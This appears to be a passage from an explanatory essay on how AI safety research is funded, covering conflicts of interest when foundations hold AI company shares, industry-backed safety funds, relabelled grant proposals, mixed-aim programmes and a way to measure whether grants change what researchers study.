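The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026. If a law or a research finding lowered the company's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, a hundred times as much as its first resilience grants. This gives the people who choose the grants a reason to prefer pandemic sensors, which don't threaten OpenAI's business, to studies that might justify limits on its models, though it doesn't prove that the Foundation will avoid such studies.

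More money of this kind may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that donors will have $370 billion in new charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. This is more true of future grants than of existing ones, because most of the money Coefficient has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

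They too have ties to AI, since Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that in early 2025 the couple moved this stake, later worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit from it personally, but their charitable work still gains if Anthropic does well. Coefficient has since pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is a better safeguard because any gains go to a charity that has no role in judging AI companies.

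AI companies also pay for outside safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked with several charities to set up a fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, but it says it has no influence over which projects receive funding. Leaving the choice to a government institute is a sensible protection, though it works less well if the institute expects to ask the company for more money later.

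Relying on AI shares to fund safety research is risky even if every donor is impartial. A fall in share prices could suddenly cut grants, while the models already in use would remain just as dangerous. Foundations can reduce this risk by selling some shares early or paying for several years of research in advance.

### Relabelled projects and mixed aims

Researchers can also win safety funding by describing their existing work differently. Open Philanthropy tried to steer applicants more precisely with *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025), which lists 21 subjects, with stars beside the funder's favourites and daggers beside those for which it would set a high bar. Researchers can learn from the list what the funder wants, but also which words to put in a proposal.

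Some projects have two purposes. In December 2025, two Canadian professors received $412,500 from Coefficient to make AI systems "safer and stronger", according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The university says the work could make AI agents more reliable and help drive "an AI-integrated future". More reliable agents are easier to sell, so the funder needs to know what the grant adds beyond commercial research.

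Whole programmes can also have mixed aims. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and human control of AI, but also AI's effects on young people. Zaremba says the Foundation chose areas that combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". Helping children use AI safely may be an excellent use of money, but it does little to prevent a global catastrophe. Without a breakdown of the $130 million, outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes towards preventing one. The $25 billion pledge is even harder to interpret because it also covers curing diseases.

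Funders could use Myers's method to find out whether their money changes research. They would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check how closely each group's later papers matched the subject of the call. If both groups' papers matched it equally closely, the call would have changed what researchers wrote in their proposals but not what they studied.
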